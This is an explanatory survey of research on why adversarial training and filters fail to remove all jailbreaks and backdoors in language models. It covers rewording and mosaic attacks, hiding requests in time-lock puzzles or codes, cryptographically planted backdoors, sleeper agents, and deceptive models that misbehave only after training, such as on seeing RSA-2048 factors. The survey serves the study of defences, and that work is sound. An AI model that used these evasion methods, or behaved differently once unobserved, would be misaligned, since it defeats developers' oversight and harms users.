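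Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues argue in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) that the same request can be worded in infinitely many ways, and that a model's safeguards have to deal with all of them. For example, a sentence of 20 words with five interchangeable choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions. But a classifier that treats the five choices alike needs to learn only 20 small equivalences, so the number of rewordings is a problem only if the classifier fails to recognise what they have in common.

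Current models often fail when a request is simply reworded or translated. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) describes hardened models that refuse an elaborate, optimised attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it. Their training had searched thoroughly around each example prompt but included too few kinds of prompt.

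To fix this, they widened the set of examples before searching around them. They took harmful answers from a standard collection and used a language model that works backwards from each answer to write prompts likely to produce it. For each harmful behaviour they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best, and trained the defender on small disturbances of those. This defender resisted attacks considerably better than defenders trained by earlier methods on fixed collections of prompts. The improvement took only 1,600 prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training fails because it covers too small a fraction of the space.

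Hu and colleagues also proved a guarantee, but it concerns an average. If the generated prompts resemble the real ones closely enough, the defender's average loss on the two sets differs by at most

$$2M\varepsilon$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ the distance between the two distributions. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the averages can differ by at most 0.1. A prompt that people almost never write has almost no effect on either average, so the defender can fail on it every time without violating the guarantee.

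### Do many attacks share a few mechanisms?

The best reply to the counting argument is that attacks that look different may work the same way, so one lesson could cover a whole class of them. For example, a person can learn to stop the cyclic attack in Go from one explanation.

There is some evidence that different jailbreaks share mechanisms inside language models. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that under three quite different jailbreak methods, the model gave less weight to the harmful request in the prompt as the attack began to work. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to carry over from one model to another if the two represent text similarly, and concludes that jailbreaks exploit something systematic rather than the quirks of single models.

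*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tested the idea more directly on a model that reads both pictures and text. The researchers compared the model's internal activity during successful and unsuccessful attacks and represented the typical difference as a single direction. When they added this direction to the activity for requests the model had refused, it complied with up to 80% of them. Adding a random direction made it comply with less than 2%, so the extracted direction itself causes compliance.

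Removing the direction cut the success rate of one collection of attacks from 84.9% to 12.4%. Directions taken from two other collections worked almost as well as a defence, with success rates that differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. This is consistent with one lesson covering many attacks. But all three collections presented their requests in the same format, as pictures combined with written words, which makes a shared direction less surprising. Also, nobody had adapted the attacks to the defence.

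Other results suggest that there are many mechanisms. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) describes small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a jailbreak will work. The researchers trained them on nine kinds of attack and tested them on a tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many of the classifiers did worse than guessing. The paper attributes this to different jailbreak methods relying on different features of the prompt. DARWIN's classifier and GPT-5.6 partially resisted held-out attacks, which also suggests that there are many mechanisms.

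The two sets of results are compatible because several kinds of attack can use dissimilar prompts yet cause the same internal change, such as less attention to the harmful request. A defence that acts on that change could therefore cover more attacks than a classifier that has only learned to recognise certain kinds of prompt. But a shared mechanism helps only if training generalises to new attacks, which KataGo's training did not.

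If training on one example of an attack mechanism were enough to fix it in every wording, the number of possible prompts would hardly matter. Suppose there are 50 mechanisms and the generator is equally likely to use any of them. It would then need about 225 successful attacks, on average, to find all 50, whether each mechanism has a thousand wordings or $10^{400}$. But if the generator uses one of the mechanisms only once in a million successful attacks, it would need about a million to find that one.

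## Is there a proof that some failures must remain?

A filter that blocks every message lets no harmful ones through, so nobody can prove that every filter must miss some. An impossibility theorem must therefore assume that the filter is somewhat useful, for example that it passes nearly all harmless messages. Several teams have proved such theorems, each with further assumptions about the defence or the model that determine whether the theorem applies to a classifier hardened by adversarial training.

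### A defence that rewrites prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a defence that rewrites prompts before a language model reads them. Let $f(x)$ be a score for how harmful the model's behaviour is on prompt $x$, and count the prompt as safe if the score is below a threshold $\tau$. The defence replaces $x$ with $D(x)$. No such defence can have all of these properties:

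- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

The theorem also assumes that $f$ is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, or all in one piece. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a series of safe prompts that gets closer and closer to some point $z$. The defence leaves each of them unchanged, so by continuity it leaves $z$ unchanged too.
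2. At least one such limit point lies outside the safe region. Otherwise the safe prompts and the remaining prompts would form two separate pieces, and the space wouldn't be connected.
3. The score of this $z$ can't be above $\tau$, because it is the limit of scores below $\tau$. It can't be below $\tau$ either, because $z$ isn't safe. So $f(z)=\tau$.
4. Since $D(z)=z$, the score after the defence is still $\tau$, and the defence isn't complete.

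The proof is correct, and a computer has checked it, but a failure on the boundary may be trivial. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the harm score of each prompt is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. A defence could leave everything up to 0.5 unchanged and replace any larger $x$ with $1-x$, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. It would fail only at exactly 0.5. A defence that kept every output at or below 0.4 would have no failures, but it would rewrite some harmless prompts between 0.4 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues similarly recommend setting the threshold where the model's behaviour is still benign.

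They also prove that a whole region can stay unsafe under a further condition. Let $K$ be the most by which the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts, and $\ell$ the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewrite. The defence can move a prompt at distance $d$ from $z$ by at most $(K+1)d$, which lowers its score by at most $\ell(K+1)d$. If the score rises from $z$ in some direction at a rate $G$, nearby prompts in that direction stay above the threshold whenever

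$$G > \ell(K+1)$$

In the number example, $G$, $\ell$ and $K$ are all 1, so the condition fails. It holds only if the defence moves prompts in directions where the harm score changes much more slowly than in the steepest direction. A sensible developer would avoid moving prompts that way.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 Turbo by arranging prompts on a grid according to how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They built a defence that met the condition by moving prompts almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the score fastest. The theorem predicted that 3 particular cells would stay unsafe. All 3 did, and 65 other cells were also unsafe with this defence. But a discontinuous defence that could move a prompt by up to eight cells left no unsafe cells on the same grid.

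Text doesn't fit the theorem well, because different prompts differ by at least one token, with nothing in between. A filter that replaces every harmful prompt with a fixed refusal makes a sudden jump, so it isn't continuous in the theorem's sense. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude such classifiers, along with any training of the model itself. They point out that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of observed prompts. But the defence may then fail only at a point between real prompts, which no attacker could send.

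Their version for finite sets does not assume continuity. It proves that a complete defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged must give two different prompts the same rewrite, because a harmful prompt it turns into a safe one ends up identical to that safe prompt. This is how a filter is supposed to work. The only practical consequence is that software for detecting attackers has to see the prompt before the defence rewrites it.

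### A filter weaker than the model it guards

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to reach a conclusion that covers ordinary classifiers. The argument relies on time-lock puzzles, sealed messages that take little computation to make but a fixed and much larger amount to open.

Suppose a filter is allowed one second of computation per message and the model behind it is allowed a minute. If an attacker encodes a harmful request as a puzzle that takes 30 seconds to solve, the model can recover the request but the filter can't. The puzzle also looks random to anyone who hasn't solved it, so the attacker can hide it in the arbitrary word choices of an ordinary message, where the filter can't detect it.

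The theorem holds for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. For each such source there are an attacker and a model such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. If $\varepsilon$ is the tiny difference that a fast filter might still detect, then

$$\Pr[\text{pass} \mid \text{harmful}] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{pass} \mid \text{harmless}] - \varepsilon$$

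A filter that passes 99% of the harmless prompts therefore passes about 99% of these harmful ones. More adversarial training wouldn't change this, because the theorem covers every filter of that speed, however it was trained.

However, the theorem shows only that such a model exists. The model has to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds, which an ordinary chat model doesn't do. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but say that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for instance, someone used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal over $60 million through Ethereum, a system for digital money and contracts. This argument is a fair warning to anyone who puts a filter around a model they don't trust, but it is weak evidence about a developer's own model, which the developer can also train.

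The theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that nobody would need the untrusted model if such a filter existed, and that someone would have to make sure the filter was safe. Redwood reasoned similarly about using a strong model to check its attacker's work. But a developer might accept the cost of running two large models if one of them had a much simpler job and a better safety record.

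Ball and colleagues prove that even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model publishes a key for encrypting messages to it. They also show that letting the filter edit prompts instead of just blocking them doesn't always help, because some hidden messages could survive the permitted edits. This second result depends on a watermark that survives the same edits, and they note that fully provable watermarks of this kind don't exist yet.

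Ball and colleagues also prove that a model can give harmful answers that look safe to any efficient filter checking them, even one more powerful than the model. In their construction, harm is defined by a puzzle too hard for the model or the filter to solve, so it appears only when the answer takes effect in the world. This is artificial, but some real harms are hard to see in advance. They give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

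### Do the discoveries of autumn 2026 weaken the argument?

The main theorem depends on the assumption that time-lock puzzles can't be opened quickly. The best-known puzzle requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes, the kind of product used in RSA encryption. The assumption is that there is no shortcut without knowing the primes.

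Ball and colleagues don't assume the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the new algorithm doesn't give comparably fast solutions to the wider class of problems known as NP. The algorithm also has no direct practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every input a computer could store.

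A proof that P equals NP would be far more damaging. It would mean that any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently, so the encryption that Ball and colleagues rely on could in principle be broken. The question was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

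On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more relevant weaknesses. Their unreleased models had helped to find flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies haven't named the affected systems. RSA is a plausible candidate, because it is one of the systems the recommended new standards would replace. If the flaw lets someone find the two primes, it also breaks the best-known time-lock puzzle.

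The theorem might hold even then, because cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles from a problem called learning with errors. This problem belongs to lattice cryptography, which also underlies several of the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their findings don't affect those standards, but they treat Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography as a separate matter. Whether those papers affect these puzzles would need to be checked separately.

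One part of the argument needs no unproven assumption. If the attacker and the model share a random key as long as the harmful message and use it only once, nobody else can distinguish the encrypted message from random text, however much computing power they have. But this requires the model to cooperate with the attacker.

### Harm assembled from harmless requests

Some harms can be assembled from harmless answers, without any hidden message. Suppose a school's assistant must not write pupils' essays. In separate conversations, a pupil asks for an outline about the causes of a war, an example of a good opening paragraph, and short summaries of five events. The pupil can then combine the answers into an essay. Even a perfect classifier would pass every request, because none of them breaks the rule.

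Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a mosaic attack, in which a user divides a task into separate requests and combines the answers. They argue that filters can't prevent it in general, because a filter that checks one request can't determine what the user will combine the answer with. They accept that the attack is often impractical, because the user has to know how to divide the task and put the pieces back together. A user who knows that much may gain little from the model.

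The same paper also proves a more extreme result about filters that see only a model's answers. Suppose the model will encode its answers in any way the user requests, and the filter doesn't know the code. For any answer the filter permits and any it forbids, there is a code that turns the forbidden answer into the permitted one. If encoded versions of a forbidden answer also count as forbidden, the filter can't safely permit anything, so it must allow either every answer or none.

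This theorem is valid, but its assumptions are easy to avoid. A filter that also sees the user's instructions may notice the request for a code, and a model trained to refuse such requests doesn't meet the assumption. Glukhov and colleagues reply that reading the instructions isn't always enough, because instructions can include programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine from the text of every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. But they acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users.

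*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, within a single conversation, a defender that keeps only a fixed number of recent prompts in memory can't always be both safe and useful. The proof uses a request that is harmless after one opening but completes something harmful after another. If the attacker puts enough filler between the opening and the request, the prompts in the defender's memory are the same in both cases. To be perfectly safe, it has to refuse both times, even when the user is honest and the request is harmless. This limits any classifier that judges messages one at a time, as DuoGuard does, no matter how many attacks it has trained on.

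They also prove that a defender can stay safe with the help of a "watchman", which keeps a record of the conversation and updates it after every message. The defender refuses whenever the record shows that an answer could lead to harm, and otherwise helps. This is safe because, at the last request the defender answers in any conversation, the record shows that answering is safe as long as the defender refuses everything afterwards. The defender does refuse everything afterwards, so no harm follows.

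This works only if the record perfectly separates safe situations from unsafe ones and refusing everything never causes harm. The requests that honest users need answered must also be safe to answer, and users whose conversations leave the same record must be able to benefit from the same answer. These assumptions exclude the hardest case, where an honest user and an attacker have had identical conversations. A watchman also can't connect a user's requests across separate conversations unless it sees all of those conversations.

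La Malfa and colleagues prove that the record may need $2^m$ different states to keep track of $m$ pieces. For 30 pieces that is about a billion states, but the watchman can store the current one as 30 ticks on a checklist. Deciding which combinations are harmful can be harder. If the watchman can only ask whether a given combination is harmful, it may have to ask about all of them. But if adding pieces never makes a harmful set harmless, it can ask about the whole set at once. That assumption seems reasonable when the harm comes from information, because an attacker can ignore the pieces he doesn't need.

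A real watchman would make mistakes. If the chance that it judges an unsafe situation to be safe is at most $\delta$ on each turn, the chance of failure in a conversation of $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$. With $\delta$ at 1% and 20 turns, the bound is 20%.

The team also trained attackers and defenders in conversations of several messages, with separate adapters for the two roles. On requests held out from training, an untrained attacker did worse against the trained defenders:

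| Model | Attacks that succeed against the original | Attacks that succeed after training | Harmless requests refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 17.0% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 63.0% | 48.5% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 4.6% | 5.0% |

None of the original models had refused any of the harmless requests. Training therefore reduced mosaic attacks without eliminating them, and it made two of the models somewhat less useful. The trained attackers in this table were considerably stronger than the untrained ones, succeeding against the original Qwen model 29% of the time, compared with 17% for the untrained attackers.

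### Behaviours that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied what training does to the model itself. They describe a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part $P_+$ and an ill-behaved part $P_-$, with a small weight $\alpha$ on the ill-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ smaller. They prove that if $\alpha$ is above zero and the two parts remain different enough, some prompt makes the model behave almost entirely like the ill-behaved part.

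The mechanism is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence. After the model reads a prompt $s$, the odds of the ill-behaved part over the well-behaved one are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The second fraction is above 1 if the ill-behaved part is more likely to produce the prompt. Wolf and colleagues assume that the logarithm of this fraction grows on average by more than some amount $\beta$ per sentence. The odds then become even after roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences.

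With $\beta = 1$ and a weight of one in a million, the attack takes about 14 sentences. If training makes the behaviour a million times rarer, cutting the weight to one in a trillion, the attack only doubles in length, to about 28 sentences. The team also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback increases $\beta$, which would shorten the attack.

By the same reasoning, putting an instruction to behave well at the start of the prompt only delays the attack. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one doesn't guarantee safety either.

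This theorem is the most relevant to adversarial training, which usually makes failures rarer without removing them. Even AdvGame's equilibrium leaves harmful answers with a small positive probability. But the theorem also requires the ill-behaved part to keep behaving badly as the prompt gets longer. Adversarial training could teach the model to recover after bad text, which might leave no such part. Prompt length is also limited. If the limit were 100 sentences and $\beta$ were 1, the attack would fail for any $\alpha$ well below $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$, so training would have to make $\alpha$ extremely small but not zero.

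The theorems differ most in what they apply to:

| Source | What it assumes | What it proves | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Continuous rewriting in a connected space, with safe prompts unchanged | Some prompt stays exactly at the harm threshold | Continuous rewriters, but not blocking classifiers or adversarial training |
| Ball and colleagues, on prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter is much faster than the model and passes innocent prompts | For some models, the filter can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones | Any such filter, however trained, but not training of the model itself |
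| Ball and colleagues, on answers | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the harm depends on solving one | Some harmful answers look safe to every efficient filter | Any efficient filter on answers, however trained |
| Glukhov and colleagues | The model encodes answers on request, and the filter doesn't know the code | The filter must allow every answer or none | Any filter that sees only answers |
| La Malfa and colleagues | The same request is harmless in one conversation and harmful in another | A fixed window of recent prompts can't give both perfect safety and usefulness | Any defender with such a window, however trained |
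| Wolf and colleagues | An ill-behaved part keeps a positive weight and stays distinct | Some prompt brings the behaviour back | Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it, including adversarial training |

### Proofs that no failure exists

Certified defences provide the opposite kind of proof, that a classifier has no failures within a small, precisely defined set of changes to an input. In the simplest case, the harm score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so if an input scores $m$ below the threshold, no change smaller than $m/L$ can push it over. This holds for every attack within that distance, including those no generator has found.

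For most neural networks, the value of $L$ that one can prove is too large to be useful. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in 2019, gets around this by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share of at least $p$, no change of Euclidean size below

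$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function as in the bound for the spheres. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, this is a change of about 1% of the scale per value. More noise could extend the guarantee, but it also hides the picture and makes the classifier less accurate.

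A certificate for text can cover an enormous number of inputs. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. A method called erase-and-check runs a filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, the method blocks every extended version of it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the certificate covers about $10^{100}$ possible endings and requires only 21 checks per prompt.

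Checking 21 versions of each prompt produces more false positives. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors across versions were independent, it would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors would probably overlap a lot, so the true figure should be lower. The guarantee also covers only text added to the end of a prompt, so it doesn't apply when an attacker rewords the request itself.

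## What if no generator can produce the input that causes the failure?

A failure may have a single trigger that no feasible search will hit. Suppose someone trains a chat model to misbehave only when a prompt contains one particular string of 16 random characters. If each character is one of 64 symbols, the number of possible strings is

$$64^{16} = 2^{96} \approx 8\times10^{28}$$

A generator that tried a billion strings a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try every candidate. The model's good behaviour on every other string gives no information about the one that causes the failure, which makes this a different problem from the number of possible prompts.

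A guided search does no better than random guessing unless near misses score differently from other failures. If the defender's score changed a little with each correct character, the generator could work out one position at a time and finish within $16 \times 64 = 1{,}024$ attempts. But if the score changes only when all 16 characters are right, a string with 15 correct characters gets the same score as a random guess. GCG then has no gradient to follow, and reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to reward.

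Real networks aren't always this exact. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Llama 2 model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The detection method put strings like "deploy" and "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of possible triggers, although none of them set off the behaviour. A person reading that list might well guess the trigger. A random string would be harder to guess this way because it has no words close to it in meaning.

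A malicious trainer can also hide a trigger in a classifier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could then sell customers a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, that guarantees approval. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can query the classifier but doesn't have the key can't feasibly find even one input where it differs from an honestly trained one.

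The generator can't find the backdoor's triggers because it doesn't have the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that having some working triggers doesn't enable anyone to make a new one, so giving the generator examples wouldn't help. Repair can also fail, since a signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

### Evidence that trainers can't fake

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in his 2019 writing on worst-case guarantees, but without assuming a malicious trainer. He imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a number published for a factoring contest. Nobody knows the factors, so even an attacker who understood the model perfectly couldn't write the prompt that makes it misbehave. If someone published the factors years later, the deployed model could come across them and misbehave.

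The example works because the factors are hard to find but easy to check, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains. Hubinger (2019) points out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would work. The date is a more practical condition. Trainers can put a false date in a prompt, but a capable model might fail only when a prompt contains detailed news of events after its training, which nobody can write correctly in advance.

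No one was known to have factored RSA-2048 by early December 2026, although smaller RSA numbers had been factored. An engineer at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits, in early September. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor the 896-bit RSA-896, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that 2,048-bit keys remained secure. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence of a break as of 5 December.

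Breaking the puzzle behind Christiano's trigger would make that trigger easy to produce, but a longer number or a different puzzle could replace it. Even if every such puzzle became easy to solve, trainers still couldn't fake a future event in full detail.

The more doubtful part of the argument is that a model would ever behave this way. Ordinary training would not lead a model to connect prime factors with misbehaviour. Hubinger has in mind a deceptive model, one that has a goal its trainers would object to and looks for signs that training is over. A filter for threatening messages has no such reason to delay misbehaving until training ends. The argument is therefore much more relevant to capable agents than to simple classifiers.

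### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and others planted a backdoor in a model and tested whether safety training would remove it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trigger as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024, which made the model behave harmfully. Hubinger's team trained the model on prompts that drew out bad behaviour without the trigger. The model learned to behave well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared, and the training could strengthen the backdoor.

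Suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt with the trigger and, by mistake, on 5% of prompts that only resemble it. The generator finds these mistakes and training penalises them. The model avoids the penalty if it stops misbehaving altogether, or if it learns to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. The measured attack success rate falls from 5% to zero in both cases, so the engineers can't tell from that rate which one happened.

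The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training can leave a failure in place if the attacker never triggers it. It is much weaker evidence that models develop hidden triggers on their own, because the researchers deliberately trained this one in with examples that showed the model when to misbehave.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on triggers planted through labelled examples. To plant one, the attacker needs enough examples for the model to learn which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers. If it is too hard to learn from examples which inputs are triggers, the attacker can't plant them this way. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because their trainer can alter the model directly or tamper with the random numbers used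 in training.

Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The proof doesn't solve the search problem, because the defender still has to find examples of the trigger. Knowing the rule isn't always enough to produce one. For example, a defender could know that the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048 and still be unable to compute them.

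But Kaneko's reasoning suggests that the most extreme triggers are unlikely to come from ordinary training examples, because no training example can contain an input that nobody can produce. A model would have to arrive at such a trigger by generalising from other cases or by planning. That seems less likely than learning bad behaviour from data, though it becomes harder to rule out as models get more capable.

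Later work on removing backdoors often starts from an easier position. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can add it to any prompt. This helps once someone has discovered a trigger, but not when the generator has never found one.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender could instead wait for the trigger and try to recognise it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game with five steps:

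1. The attacker chooses a function, such as a classifier, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the function's output on the trigger, and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the changed function with the trigger.
5. The defender has to say which pair it received.

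The defender learns the function from random examples, predicts its output on the input being checked, and compares the prediction with the actual output. If the trigger is rare, the examples will almost certainly miss it, so the defender learns the original function even when given the changed one. A mismatch then suggests that the input is a trigger.

How well this works depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible combination. With $m$ examples, the chance of a mistake in one comparison is at most about

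$$\frac{d}{m} + m\varepsilon$$

The first term is the chance of a wrong prediction, and the second is the chance that the examples include a changed output. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker changed one output in a billion. With a million examples, each term is 0.1%, so the defender would be right at least 99.8% of the time. This defence gets easier as triggers get rarer, even though searching for them gets harder.

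Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient defender can detect the trigger for general circuits of reasonable size, because the attacker can scramble the changed function enough to hide the trigger. A fast defence does exist for simple functions, such as small decision trees, when the inputs are uniformly random.

The game also requires the attacker's method to work for a trigger picked at random from ordinary inputs. Without that rule, the attacker could start with a function that already has a backdoor, and the defender couldn't tell which version was the original. The factors of RSA-2048 aren't a typical input, so the result doesn't directly cover Christiano's earlier example.

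### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Christiano's own answer to this problem was relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger developed in more detail. The attacker only has to describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, and this description is called a pseudo-input. For RSA-2048, it could be "a prompt that contains the two factors", which anyone can write without knowing the factors.

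An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is and how likely the model is to misbehave in it. In Hubinger's version, the penalty for the model is roughly

$$\max_{\alpha} \; P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is a description and both probabilities refer to the model's use after training. If one prompt in a million will contain the factors and the model would misbehave on 90% of those, the penalty is $9\times10^{-7}$. The first factor stops the attacker from winning with situations that will never occur.

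Christiano's original version instead restricted which descriptions are allowed. "An input that contains X" would be valid, but "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone" would not, because no model could be safe in every situation that fits it. He also wanted the attacker to be able to find a bad description easily whenever one exists. Honest mistakes don't count as "unacceptable", so the goal is narrower than building a classifier that never makes an error.

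The second probability is the difficult one to estimate, because the overseer can't run the model on a prompt that nobody can write. It has to predict the behaviour from the model's internal workings. Hubinger concludes that the method depends heavily on tools for inspecting models, and that these tools have to work even on a model that is trying to deceive them.

The overseer would be a stronger system built from the model in training, so a deceptive model could corrupt its own supervision. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers trust, and going back through saved versions to find where a problem began. This is sensible if the problem appears gradually enough for the earlier version to notice. He presents a research agenda and no experiments, so it is unknown how well any of this works in practice.

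Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a much simpler version of the estimate in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried methods of estimating how often small language models would output a particular token on random inputs, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would rarely produce the token.

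One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected their estimates for the search. The other group recorded the model's internal activity or output scores on ordinary samples and extrapolated. One of these methods split each recorded internal state into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Search gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

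But Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because search has to find an example of the failure, and so struggles in the same cases as adversarial training. If extrapolation became accurate enough, developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of failure without finding an input that causes it. That is a long way off for a trigger like the 16-character string, which a random string matches with probability about $10^{-29}$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still gives $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ as its example of extremely small probabilities.

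### Attacking the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training has been tested much more. The attacker leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at some layer and $g_\theta$ the rest of the network. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

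This is the usual min-max formula, except that the change $\delta$ comes after part of the network has already processed the input.

Suppose one number inside the model is normally 0 and becomes 1 when the 16-character string appears, and the model misbehaves whenever the number is above 0.5. An attacker who can change the number by up to 0.6 can raise it past 0.5 and cause the misbehaviour without knowing the string. Training can then break the link between that number and the bad behaviour. If the limit is 0.3, the attacker can't reach 0.5, so it finds no failure and the backdoor stays. A real network may spread this information over thousands of activations, so the attacker follows the gradient to find a combination of changes that causes the failure.

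Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, planted triggers in three kinds of model and then trained the models on clean data. They compared latent attacks with attacks on the input or, for text, on the numerical codes that represent the words. For each method they measured the best available trade-offs between robustness and performance on ordinary inputs. The table shows how much more the latent method improved these trade-offs in the two classifiers:

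| Classifier | Test | Extra improvement from latent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 18 kinds of attack not used in training | 68% |
| Photographs | Planted triggers: small patches | 68% |
| Photographs | Planted triggers: natural features | 1.5% |
| Injuries in stories | Human-written attacks | 1.1% |
| Injuries in stories | Planted triggers | 1.0% |

The injury classifier used Redwood's data and the same type of model, so its tiny gain suggests that latent attacks wouldn't have solved Redwood's problem. The third model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that wrote text. Latent attacks removed its planted triggers better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another, although the triggers were the same. In some runs, both methods made a trigger more entrenched, as happened in *Sleeper Agents*, and random changes to the activations sometimes did too.

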